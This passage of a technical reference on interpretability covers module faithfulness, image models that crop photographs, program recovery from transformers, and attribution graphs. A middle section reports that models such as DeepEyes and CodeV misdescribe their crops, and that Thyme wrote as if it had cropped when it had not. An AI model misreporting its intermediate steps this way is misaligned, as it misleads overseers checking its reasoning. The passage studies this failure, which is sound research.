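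Filter can also become redundant because a word's vector carries information about its neighbors, as in the model by Hu and colleagues. A find module that receives only "car" from the phrase "red car" may still return only red cars. One model's find[llamas] marked none of the llamas in a picture, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and these llamas were not eating. To address this, Subramanian and colleagues blanked out the other words before computing the vector. Faithfulness rose from 0.28 to 0.33, and accuracy fell from 69.6% to 67.3%. Recall improved but precision dropped, so the modules were marking more regions, both right and wrong. The score for relocate fell from 0.19 to 0.13, perhaps because a phrase like "top of" means little without its neighbors.

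A more direct remedy is to train modules on their own jobs. The researchers pretrained find and filter on questions such as "Are there any red cars?", using pictures in which people had already labeled the objects. This raised faithfulness from 0.28 to 0.36 without reducing accuracy, but it requires a suitable set of labeled pictures. Pretraining and isolated words together added 0.19, more than the 0.13 sum of their separate gains. This makes sense because labels for all the cars don't match the input "red car".

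Supervision worked even better on text, reducing the module error from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly improving the answers. The labels came from rules of thumb and covered only the modules that find numbers and dates. The error of the `find` module also fell, from 13.7 to 7.6, presumably because the number module, once supervised, needs a sensible input from `find`.

Hu and colleagues had earlier left less room for drift by building filter out of find. Their filter runs find on the new word and keeps the smaller of the two numbers at each position, so it has no learned parts of its own, though find itself can still drift.

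Drift can also start with the list of operations. "Longest touchdown" should become a search for touchdowns, then a step that picks the largest number. If the list has no such step, the program shrinks to find[touchdown], and find must learn to pick the longest one. A model trained without sorting and comparison modules missed a two-yard touchdown in one passage. Its module error was 8.4, which Subramanian and colleagues describe as a significant deterioration. That is worse than the supervised model's 6.5 but better than the unsupervised model's 11.2, so the result supports their argument only if this model's module outputs were also supervised. The remedy would be to add the missing operations, which here also goes with better answers, but designers have to anticipate what people will ask.

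Designers can cover questions they did not anticipate by adding a bypass, a module that reads the passage and produces the answer in one step. Adding one improved the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 but raised the module error from 6.9 to 9.5. The bypass also harms programs that don't use it, because whenever the model does use it, the other modules get no training and the network that encodes the text for all the modules learns to do the reasoning internally.

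Some of the supplied programs may also have trained modules to do something other than what their names say. For a brown dog with its tongue extended, one program finds the brown dog, finds it again to locate its tongue, and then uses with-relation to connect the two. The tongue already belongs to the dog, so with-relation is redundant and can learn any operation that doesn't change the answer.

### Whether faithful modules generalize better

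Modules that perform the operations they are named for might also work in new combinations, which would give designers a practical reason to accept the loss of accuracy.

The more faithful image models were no better at handling kinds of programs they had not been trained on, and the least faithful one tended to do best. Subramanian and colleagues trained the models on short programs and tested them on longer ones, trained them on programs with at most one filter and tested them on programs with several, and held back every program that used filter and with-relation together for testing.

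The result was the opposite on text. The researchers trained the model on questions involving maximums and "greater than", then tested it on questions involving minimums and "less than", with correct programs supplied. Supervising module outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3.

The tests differ in ways that could explain this. A question about the shortest touchdown needs the same list of touchdowns as one about the longest, so a model with a working find module has most of what it needs for both. The image tests mainly used longer or more complicated programs, and the "faithful" modules there were still wrong much of the time. Errors accumulate over a long program, and a count module that can see the image may be able to correct them. Supervision clearly helped the text model generalize, but faithful modules may be only part of the reason, because the supervised model also received extra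 information about numbers and dates.

### When a prompt defines the module

Language models can now write the program and run its steps. In *GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o reads a question and some documents and writes a short program for each sentence of its answer. The main operations are paraphrase, compression (shortening a sentence) and fusion (merging several sentences). A step can include an instruction, such as "Focus on the starting point of the Ohio River." GPT-4o then runs each step with a separate prompt that describes the task.

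Here the operation's meaning comes from a written description, which a language model can usually follow without training on this task. The module also receives only its instruction and input sentences, not the original question or the other documents. This is a stronger form of the isolation that Subramanian and colleagues imposed on words, but it is incomplete because the model that writes the instruction has access to everything and can include some of that information in the instruction.

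Wan and colleagues checked whether the output of each step follows from its input:

| Module | Long answers | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 96.3% | 90.4% |
| Compression | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Paraphrase | 93.1% | 82.8% |

These figures are far better than those for the image modules, but the test is much easier to pass. A fusion step that ignored one of its two sentences would pass, and so would a compression step that shortened nothing. In one example, the instruction was to describe the length and endpoint of the Ohio River, but the output also included its starting point, its direction and the regions it borders. That output would still pass, because everything in it followed from the source sentences.

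The system automatically cites every sentence that a step receives, so a step that ignores part of its input still cites the sentences it ignored. When the researchers used an automatic judge to test whether the citations supported the text, precision was about 77% on both sets of questions. This could mean that many of the cited sentences contributed little, but the judge also makes mistakes. In a check on 50 examples, it agreed with people 78.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Differences of a few points between modules are therefore weak evidence that one module cites better than another.

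The separate steps do make repairs quick. When an output failed the check, the system generated five alternatives and kept the first that passed. On the long answers, this reduced the share of failed steps from 4.5% to 2.8% and added 1.8 seconds per question. On the factual questions, the share fell only from 14.2% to 12.3%.

Wan and colleagues also gave the system a finished answer and had it write a program that would reproduce it. The sources in these programs matched the ones people had marked much better than the sources from a plain prompt did, with an F1 of 47.4 against 7.8. Because the program was written after the answer, it shows only how the text could have been assembled from those sources. That is useful for checking the claims, but it is not a record of how the answer was produced.

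### Correct values that the answer may not need

Even a perfect score for module-wise faithfulness would not test whether later steps used the marks. The find module could mark exactly the right dogs while a flexible count module relied mostly on visual features of the whole scene. Conversely, if find also does the filtering and the filter module does nothing, find's output doesn't match its name, but the answer depends on that output completely. Only intervening on a module's output can show whether the answer depends on it.

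This gap is easy to see in recent image models, many of which answer questions about large photographs by asking for a crop, an enlarged view of one part of the picture, and then writing about what it shows. Crop is a fixed operation that always returns the requested rectangle, but the rectangle may not contain the right object, and the model may not use what it shows. *ToolVision* (2026) describes cropping the wrong area as a failure "that no error message ever flags". In an example from the same paper, a tool for measuring distance detected three objects that matched "window marked b" and used the first.

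In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models on V*, a set of 191 questions about small objects in large photographs. For each correct answer, they asked GPT-4o whether any of the model's crops contained the object in question. At least one crop did for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. The models see the full photograph from the start, so they can often answer without a useful crop. A third model, Thyme, often wrote as if it had a cropped image when it had not run the crop.

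Hou and colleagues blame training that rewards only the final answer or the use of a tool. They also rewarded their model, CodeV, when a second model judged that a crop contained useful evidence. CodeV's answers included a relevant crop 1.3 to 2 times as often as those of other tool-using models, with similar or better accuracy. This remedy is much like supervising module outputs.

The model's crops improved, but it still did not read them correctly. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced each model's first crop with either a correct crop or a random one without the object, then checked what the model wrote next.

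| Model | Denied an object that was there | Reported an object that was not | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI (Zhao and colleagues' model) | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |

DeepEyes almost always said the object was present and CodeV usually said it was absent, so the text from both models gave little information about the crop. Even when CodeV had chosen the crop itself, it said the object was absent from 84.1% of the crops that contained it. In these cases, a reader following its steps would see a correct crop, a false statement about it, and often a correct answer.

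The test covers only what the models write about a crop, and a model could write "not visible" and still use the crop in its answer. But access to crops barely helped these models. DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and CodeV requested crops for over 94% of questions, yet access to them raised accuracy by at most 3 points and sometimes lowered it.

Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training to see how this develops. The model's accuracy on V* without crops rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the rate at which it reported objects that were not in the crop rose from 51.7% to 100%. They suggest that the model needed the crops less as it got better at answering from the full photograph, and that nothing in the reward discouraged false statements about the crops.

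To counter this, they trained their own model only on questions for which a correct crop would still help:

accuracy with the correct crop − accuracy without it ≥ a set minimum

They recalculated both figures during training, because a question that needs a crop at the start may not need one later. The trained model described crops far more accurately and scored 90.1% on V*, up from 78.5% before this training. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since they also rewarded answering without crops when possible and included questions that could not be answered from the picture. The model still reported a missing object 18.2% of the time with crops it had chosen itself.

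Researchers have not agreed on what makes a good intermediate step. Hou and colleagues accept an answer if any of its crops contains the object. *FaithEyes* (2026) also requires the crop to focus on the object, so a near copy of the full photograph fails. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) gives a model only the crops and tests whether they are enough to answer the question. *R^2* (2026) instead tests whether the crop was necessary, and its annotators are warned that neither a correct answer nor a crop of the right region proves that the crop helped. A crop can pass the first three tests and fail the last if the object was already clear in the full photograph.

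Crops matter a great deal when questions do need a closer look. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has 300 questions about small details, almost all of which take up less than 1% of the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 56.00% correctly with crops and 16.33% without. To check that the gain came from the contents of the crops, Chen and colleagues replaced them with black rectangles of the same size, and they report that success depended on the real crops. Not every model used the crops well. GPT-5.4 requested about 11 per question but answered only 31.22% correctly, and Qwen3-VL requested fewer than two and gained just 3 points.

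## Recovering programs from trained transformers

Almost every model described so far came with a list of operations that its designers had written or at least named. Ordinary networks, such as the transformers behind current language models, have no such list and contain only layers of arithmetic. To read a program from a transformer, a researcher has to choose a language for the program, infer the program from the network's weights or behavior, and check how well it matches the network.

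### Attention heads and RASP

A transformer divides a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each position. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, the head computes a query vector and scores it against a key vector from every position it has access to, which in most language models means that position and all earlier ones. A softmax turns the scores into weights, which the head uses to average a third set of vectors, the values. The head then adds the result to the vector at the current position. For example, a head that always puts its full weight on the previous position copies information about each token to the next position. Between rounds of attention, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) changes the vector at each position without using the vectors at other positions.

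RASP is a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, and its basic instructions correspond to these parts. "Select" compares positions to determine where to read, "aggregate" averages what is there, and element-wise operations change each position separately. This two-line program copies a list of numbers:

```
previous = aggregate(select(key position = query position − 1), token)
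next     = aggregate(select(key's previous = query's token), token)
```

The query position is the one that reads, and the key position is one it might read from. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9, followed by a separator, and the model has already copied the first two numbers:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| token | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 | 23 |
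| previous | – | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator | 14 |
| next | | | | | | 23 | 6 |

The token at position 7 is 23. Only position 3 has 23 as its previous token, and it holds 6, so the program returns 6. If 23 appeared twice in the list, followed once by 6 and once by 9, the program would return an even mixture of 6 and 9, so it works only for lists without repeats. It also needs an extra rule to get from the separator to the first number.

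This is a simplified version of a program that Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recovered from a trained transformer in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. Nobody had specified this way of copying for the model.

### Code from recurrent networks

Researchers extracted code from simpler networks first. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, worked with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. For each task, they searched for the smallest network that solved it perfectly, converted its weights to a simpler equivalent form, and collected its hidden states. When a network had learned to add binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which can stand for two bits. Replacing each hidden state with its bits turns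 the network into a lookup table, and a search then finds the shortest formula that reproduces the table:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here c and d are the current digits, b is the carry, and a is the output digit. The symbol ^ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the method people learn at school, and Michaud and colleagues used a formal verification tool to prove that it adds binary numbers of any length.

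They found correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. They had already dropped every task that their networks couldn't learn, so in the other 30 the network had learned the task but the method failed to extract a correct program. In some, the hidden states were so noisy that the lookup table contained a few wrong numbers, and no short formula fitted it. In others, such as finding the most common number so far, the network stored information as continuous quantities that did not form clusters.

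One of their examples shows how much readability can depend on the form of the weights. The network had learned to add the last five numbers, and the programs extracted from it with and without the simplifying step computed the same sums. Without the step, the program began by setting its five variables to 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, then updated them with formulas that mean nothing to a reader. With the step, the variables just held the last five numbers.

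In early work from 2023, Friedman, Wettig and Chen restricted transformers during training so that they could convert each part directly into discrete code. The resulting programs mostly handled categories rather than arithmetic.

### Training a transformer to be readable

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) build on that design but aim to recover formulas. An ordinary transformer adds the output of every part into one vector per position, where different pieces of information overlap. Their Discrete Transformer instead keeps a list of numbers at each position, and every part appends its result to the list. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another. The MLP consists of separate small networks, each of which usually reads two numbers and returns one. The answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list.

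Training begins with soft selection, in which each part of the model reads a blend of numbers. The weights gradually sharpen until each part reads single entries (hard selection). Zhang and colleagues tracked how much worse the model did with hard selection, and the gap closed shortly after the model had learned the task. Kurach and colleagues switched to hard selection only after training, and their models failed on four of ten tasks.

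The extraction then checks whether each attention head always reads a fixed number of positions back, or always reads the largest or smallest value in a recent stretch. For each small network, it records the inputs and outputs and searches for a short formula that fits them. Finally, it works backward from the answer and keeps only the parts that contribute to it.

One task was to output 1 if exactly one of the current and previous bits is 1. With rounded coefficients and slightly rearranged, the extracted program is:

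```
V0 = current bit
V1 = previous bit      (head 0)
V2 = previous bit      (head 1)
V3 = 3.57 × (V1 − 0.41) × (V0 − 0.41) − 0.61
output = −0.56 × V3 + 0.17 × V0 + 0.10 × V2 + 0.07 × V1
```

| Current bit | Previous bit | V3 | Output | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.47 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.47 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | −0.01 | 0 |

The program is correct, but V3 is not a quantity a programmer would have a name for. Algebra software reduces the whole program to current + previous − 2 × current × previous. That formula makes it much easier to check whether the procedure is right, but it no longer lists the model's steps. It omits V3 and doesn't show that two heads do the same job, so a reader who wants to know what the model did is better off reading the original program.

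Zhang and colleagues tried 29 tasks, most of them from Michaud and colleagues' collection, with models of one or two layers and sequences of ten numbers. Twenty-four tasks had whole-number answers, and the extracted program was always right on 20 of them. The older method, with its recurrent networks, managed 21. The four shortfalls varied widely:

| Task | Accuracy of the extracted program |
|---|---|
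| Binary addition | 99% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 98% |
| Binary division by 3 | 67% |
| Motion in a magnetic field | 2% |

These figures compare the program's output with the correct answers, so a low figure could mean that the model never learned the task or that the extraction went wrong. On the other five tasks, which involve continuous quantities such as the height of a falling object, typical errors were below 0.01. Michaud and colleagues' method could not handle such tasks.

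The tasks suit the method in two ways. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognizing palindromes. For tasks that require memory, they also gave the model its own earlier answers, so to compute a running total it only has to add the current number to its last answer.

The restrictions also influence which program the model learns. To find the larger of two numbers, the model usually computed previous + max(0, current − previous). When the researchers removed its small networks, it learned a head that copied the larger number directly. In a simulation of a spring, it normally learned

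y(t) = y(t−1) − y(t−2) + x(t)

and when they blocked access to the last two answers, it learned

y(t) = −y(t−3) + x(t) + x(t−1)

Substituting the first equation into itself gives the second, so the two agree. This control is useful to a scientist who wants a law in a particular form. But it also makes a program from a Discrete Transformer weak evidence about how an ordinary transformer does the same task.

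### Rewriting an ordinary transformer

Huang and colleagues start by training transformers, each on a single task. The transformers have a standard design, similar to the language model GPT-2, with one to four layers, one to four heads per layer, and vectors of 16 to 256 numbers.

They first translate the whole model into a version of RASP. Each route that information can take through the network becomes a separate variable, so each line of the program refers to something recognizable, such as tokens or positions, rather than to an entry in a vector. The translation is exact if layer normalization, a step that rescales each vector by how spread out its numbers are, can be replaced with a fixed linear operation.

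The translated program can be enormous. A model with one layer and four heads that finds the most common character in a string becomes 56 lines of code, while a model for the same task with four layers of four heads becomes 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues therefore prune the program. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection and train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the model's outputs the same. A closed connection passes on a constant regardless of the input. To keep the job manageable, they prune large groups of connections before writing out the individual lines. Pruning reduced both models to equivalent three-line programs.

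In the last step, they try to replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with named operations from a library, such as "key position = query position − 1". They count a program as recovered if, on at least 90% of inputs, it gives the same prediction as the model at every position where the model has to make one.

### A bracket program in full

One of the recovered programs has four lines. It comes from a model that reads a string of opening brackets (a) and closing brackets (b), nested at most four deep, and predicts at every point which symbols may come next.

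```
1. a1 = aggregate(all positions so far, token)
2. new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
3. scores = new_a1
4. prediction = sigmoid(scores)
```

Line 1 gives every position so far the same weight, so a1 contains the fraction of tokens that are a, b or the marker that begins every string. Line 2 turns these fractions into a score for each possible next symbol. Line 3 passes the scores on unchanged, and line 4 squeezes each into the range from 0 to 1. A symbol may come next if its score from line 2 is positive. According to Huang and colleagues, line 2 follows these rules:

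- a may come next if (fraction of a) − (fraction of b) is less than 4 × (fraction of start markers).
- b may come next if the fraction of a is greater than the fraction of b.
- The string may end if the two fractions are equal.

| String so far | Start marker | a | b | a − b | 4 × start marker | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | a, end |
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | a, b |
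| aaaa | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 4/5 | 4/5 | b |
| aaaab | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | a, b |
| aaaabbbb | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | 0 | 4/9 | a, end |

A programmer would keep a counter and add or subtract 1 at each bracket. An average can't give this count directly, because it loses the length of the string. The start marker provides the missing length because it appears exactly once, so its fraction is 1 divided by the number of tokens. Dividing a − b by that fraction would give the depth. The model gets the same effect without dividing, by comparing a − b with four times the marker's fraction.

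The program also suggests that the model should make more errors on long strings. In a string of 150 brackets, the values of a − b at depths three and four differ by only 1/151, so line 2 has to separate two very close values. The model's accuracy was 100% on strings of up to 100 brackets and 98.3% on strings of 101 to 150, which is consistent with this, though other explanations are possible.

Line 2 is still a learned MLP. Huang and colleagues could not replace it with a named operation, so they ran it on sample inputs, displayed 11 of the results, and inferred the rules. Most recovered programs require some interpretation of this kind. Across all of them, named operations replaced 34% of the select steps, 30% of the steps that produce output scores, and 19% of the MLPs. The rest are tables of numbers or learned functions that a person has to interpret. These need to be read as carefully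 as a module called "find", although here a person chooses the name after inspecting the step rather than before training.

### Which models had a program to find

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected to find short programs mainly in models that still worked on the longer inputs, because earlier theory had linked the two.

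| | Tasks | Model worked on long inputs | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms (sorting, copying, counting and so on) | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages (rules about strings of symbols) | 17 | 14 | 9 |

The programs matched their models on about 95% of inputs on average. In these tests, the method found no program for any model that failed on long inputs. For six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs but poor on long ones, Huang and colleagues also tried matching only the short inputs. They then found readable programs for three of the six, so a model can be almost always right on the inputs it was trained for without containing a short program that this method can find.

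They attribute these failures to the models, which apparently rely on a mix of shortcuts. That is plausible for the models that broke down on long inputs. It's less convincing for the five languages where the model was always right on long inputs but the method still failed, in each case because layer normalization mattered. One of the five is the bracket task with a maximum depth of three. The method recovered programs for depths of two, four and twelve, so depth three probably has a short algorithm too, which the method missed. For another of the five, however, theory predicts that a closely related version of RASP has no suitable program.

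The link between working on long inputs and yielding a readable program also looks weaker when training is repeated. Huang and colleagues trained ten models on each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random starting values. Of the 80 models, 56 worked on long inputs and 56 yielded programs, but the two groups were not identical. On one task, two models yielded programs even though none of the ten worked on long inputs. All ten models worked on long inputs on another task, but only seven yielded programs.

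The starting values sometimes changed the recovered program, as they did in Neural Programmer. All ten models that found the most common character yielded the same program, but seven models that copied strings with no repeated pair of symbols yielded four different ones.

### Writing code for the heads of a language model

Language models learn from general text, so no single task defines what their program should do. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, try to explain only which tokens each attention head attends to. They studied 1,664 heads in four models that are small by current standards: 144 each in BERT and GPT-2, 704 in TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights), and 672 in a version of Llama with about 3 billion weights.

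For each head, they recorded the attention weights on simple children's stories and put the largest ones into a prompt. Another language model, usually Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote a Python function that takes a sentence and returns a predicted table of weights. The model was then shown where the function's predictions were best and worst, and could revise the function once. The whole library cost about $150 to produce.

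Hayes and colleagues score a function by its overlap with the real weights:

score = sum of min(real weight, predicted weight) / sum of max(real weight, predicted weight)

Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its weight to the first token and 0.3 to the previous one, and a program gives all its weight to the first. The score is 0.7 / 1.3, or 0.54. In general, a program that puts a share m of the weight in the right place scores m / (2 − m), because the weights at each position add to 1. A score of 0.69 means that about 82% of the weight is in the right place.

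After writing one program for each head, Hayes and colleagues tried all of a model's programs on each of its heads and kept the best match. The average best score was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama. An appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 (61%) and TinyLlama (67%), and they do not explain the difference. BERT, whose heads can also look ahead in the text, had the lowest scores.

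The best program for a head came from another head in 95.8% of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9% for TinyLlama. With their own programs, the heads averaged only 46% and 28%, respectively. Many heads do similar things, such as putting most of their weight on the first token, so a well-written program for one can fit dozens of others. This makes the library useful as a catalog of common patterns, but when hundreds of heads share a few programs, the programs don't reveal much about what makes each head different.

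### Putting the programs back

Hayes and colleagues then replaced the real attention weights with the programs' predictions while the model ran, starting with the best matches. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. They report an average increase as low as 16% after replacing a quarter of the heads. When they used programs from the wrong category instead, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads.

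Deleting the heads is a more demanding comparison, because language models can often do without some of them. In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted. Hayes and colleagues suspect that the easiest heads to match mostly attend to the first token and contribute little.

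The models could also answer multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations with 30% to 40% of their heads replaced by programs, without a significant loss of accuracy. But in Hayes and colleagues' own comparison, GPT-2 did about as well with the heads deleted as with programs in their place until roughly half were gone, and TinyLlama did until about a third were. For those two models, the results mostly show that the heads weren't needed for these questions. Hayes and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they conclude that their method can almost completely capture the role of up to 30% to 40% of heads. Each set also had only 200 questions, too few to reliably detect a loss of two or three points.

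Even a program with a perfect score would explain only part of what an attention head does. It predicts which tokens the head attends to, but not what information the head copies from them. It may also compute this differently from the head. The programs read the sentence and can call software that labels its grammar, whereas the head works from vectors that earlier layers have changed. The programs also don't explain the MLPs, which do much of a transformer's computation.

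### What each approach gives up

| | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Hayes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Special design, 1 or 2 layers | Standard design, 1 to 4 layers | Existing language models |
| Training | One task | One task | General text |
| What the program covers | The whole model | The whole model | Where each head looks |
| Success | Always right on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks | Program recovered for 17 of 28 tasks | A best match for every head, often a poor one |
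| Closeness | Errors below 0.01 on continuous tasks | About 95% of inputs | Average score of 61% to 79%, lower for BERT |

Constraining the network makes it much easier to read. In a Discrete Transformer, the reader knows in advance that every head copies a number and every small network combines a few numbers. But the resulting program describes a model that was built to be readable. If a hospital or a bank already uses an ordinary transformer, training a readable one on the same task would produce a second model, which might reach the same answers by a different procedure. Replacing the original with the readable model would solve that problem, but so far this is feasible only for tasks about as hard as adding two numbers.

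Fitting code to a finished model avoids the substitution but leaves something unexplained. For Huang and colleagues, this is the roughly 5% of inputs where program and model disagree, along with the learned functions that a person still has to interpret. For Hayes and colleagues, it is most of the network. Even a small unexplained part can matter a great deal if it contains the unusual cases a reader wanted to check, and an average score does not identify those cases. Interventions are also needed to establish whether the network gets its results in the same way as the program, because a close match in behavior does not show this.

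Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple RASP program could describe a whole language model, because its training text is so varied, but they think one might describe parts of it. Researchers have found attention heads in real language models that copy text much as the two-line program does, by looking for an earlier occurrence of the current token and reading what came next. To explain more than such fragments, researchers currently have to use less general methods, such as tracing one answer at a time with an attribution graph.

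## Tracing an answer through a large language model

An attribution graph covers one prompt and one output token. It shows which internal features of the model contributed to that token and how strongly they influenced one another.

Earlier graphs used larger parts of the network as nodes. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated the search for the attention heads and MLPs that matter for a task. Their method works backward from the output and tests each connection by replacing the value passing along it with one from a different prompt. If the output hardly changes, the method leaves the connection out. The result shows which parts a task depends on, but someone still has to work out what each part does. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is hard because a head or an MLP does many unrelated jobs. Single neurons are smaller, but they also often respond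 to several unrelated things.

### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues first train a substitute for the model's MLPs, a network that they call a cross-layer transcoder. Its units are the features. There are millions of them, but training keeps almost all of them at zero on any given token, so each one tends to respond to something fairly specific, such as text about Texas. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had earlier used transcoders that imitate one layer each. In the newer version, a feature reads the model's vector at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

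features at layer k = JumpReLU(W_enc × vector at layer k)

imitated MLP output at layer m = sum over layers k ≤ m of W_dec(k → m) × features at layer k

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and replaces it with 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the two sets of weights, W_enc and W_dec, to bring the imitated outputs close to the real ones while penalizing active features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from October 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features. About 235 were active on an average token, and the imitation had an error of 21.7%.

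That error is too large for the substitute to stand in for the model. In a smaller, 18-layer model where the error was only about 11.5%, the version with substituted MLPs chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test set excluded the prompts on which the original was most confident.

For a single prompt, the researchers therefore correct the substitute by adding error terms equal to the difference between the real and imitated MLP outputs. They also fix the attention weights and layer normalization scales at their values from the real model's run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt, but the corrections guarantee that match, so it is not evidence that the two work the same way.

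With attention and normalization fixed, influence reduces to multiplication and addition:

strength of the arrow from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

A feature's total input is the sum of the values on its incoming arrows. For example, a "Texas" feature that receives 3.0 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.5 from a "state" feature and −0.4 from an error term has a total input of 3.1. If its threshold is 1, its activation is also 3.1.

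The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the next step is pruning. For each node, the method ignores the signs of the incoming arrows and rescales them to add up to 1. It then multiplies these shares along every path to the output and adds up the paths. If the output gets 0.6 of its input from Texas and 0.2 directly from Dallas, and Texas gets 0.8 of its input from Dallas, then the total influence of Dallas is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. When a matrix A holds all the shares, one formula gives the influence of every node on every other:

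B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning removes nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output. It typically removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the behavior that the graph explains by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

People do the rest by hand. They label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely, then group features that play the same role in the prompt. When the 18-layer model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D mattered here, so the researchers treated the three as one node. They tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all the cases they needed.

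### How this differs from a program graph

In the medal program, "argmax" is code that anyone can run on another table. In the graph, a node labeled "Texas" is a number, and an arrow from it records how much that number added to another node on one prompt. A new prompt activates different features and produces different attention weights, so it needs a new graph. One graph can show how the model reached "Austin", but not what it would do with a question about Nevada.

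The labels are also less reliable, because the label "Texas" is somebody's summary of a set of examples, whereas a designer names argmax and writes code to match. One of the Texas features responds specifically to law and government in Texas, which hardly matters for a question about the state's capital but could matter for other questions.

Arithmetic gives some idea of how often people mislabel features, because researchers can test a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when it responds. Ameisen and colleagues say they had made numerous mistakes when labeling the same features from ordinary text. They thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5" when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Similar mistakes would be much harder to notice in a feature about refusals or medical symptoms, because nobody can test it on every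 possible input.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found both in the graph. Simplified, the two-step route looks like this:

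```
"Dallas"  → Texas ─────────┐
                           ├→ say "Austin" → "Austin"
"capital" → say a capital ─┘
```

There are also direct arrows from Dallas features to Austin features, which skip Texas.

The graph describes the patched substitute, so the researchers tested the graph by changing features inside the real model. They finalized the labels and groups before measuring the effects.

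| Change | What the model then said |
|---|---|
| None | "Austin" |
| Suppress the Dallas features | other state capitals |
| Suppress the "say a capital" features | words that are not capitals |
| Suppress Texas and activate California | "Sacramento" |

They took the California features from a second prompt, which asked about the state containing Oakland. This swap is the best evidence for the two-step route because it predicts a specific wrong answer, "Sacramento". Many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Austin", but few would lead it to answer "Sacramento" instead.

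The other tests provide weaker evidence than they seem to. The researchers suppressed a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which the feature never reaches by itself. Their procedure also fixes the outputs of the layers it changes, so effects on features within those layers have to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and rely most on the model's output.

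Even the swap doesn't measure how much of the original answer came through Texas, because the direct route from Dallas was active at the same time and also promoted "Austin". An account that included only the two-step route would correctly describe part of the computation, but the model might have said "Austin" without that route. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied.

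### How 36 + 59 becomes 95

The addition example from the start of this reference comes from the same research. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main routes. One estimates the size of the answer, using features that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 and a feature for sums near 92. The other works out that the last digit is 5, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The routes then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

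In a network like this, a feature cannot recognize a sum directly from the two numbers, which is why there is a lookup step in the middle. A feature adds up its inputs and responds if the total is high enough. Write f(a, b) for the total when the numbers are a and b. Because each number makes its own separate contribution,

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

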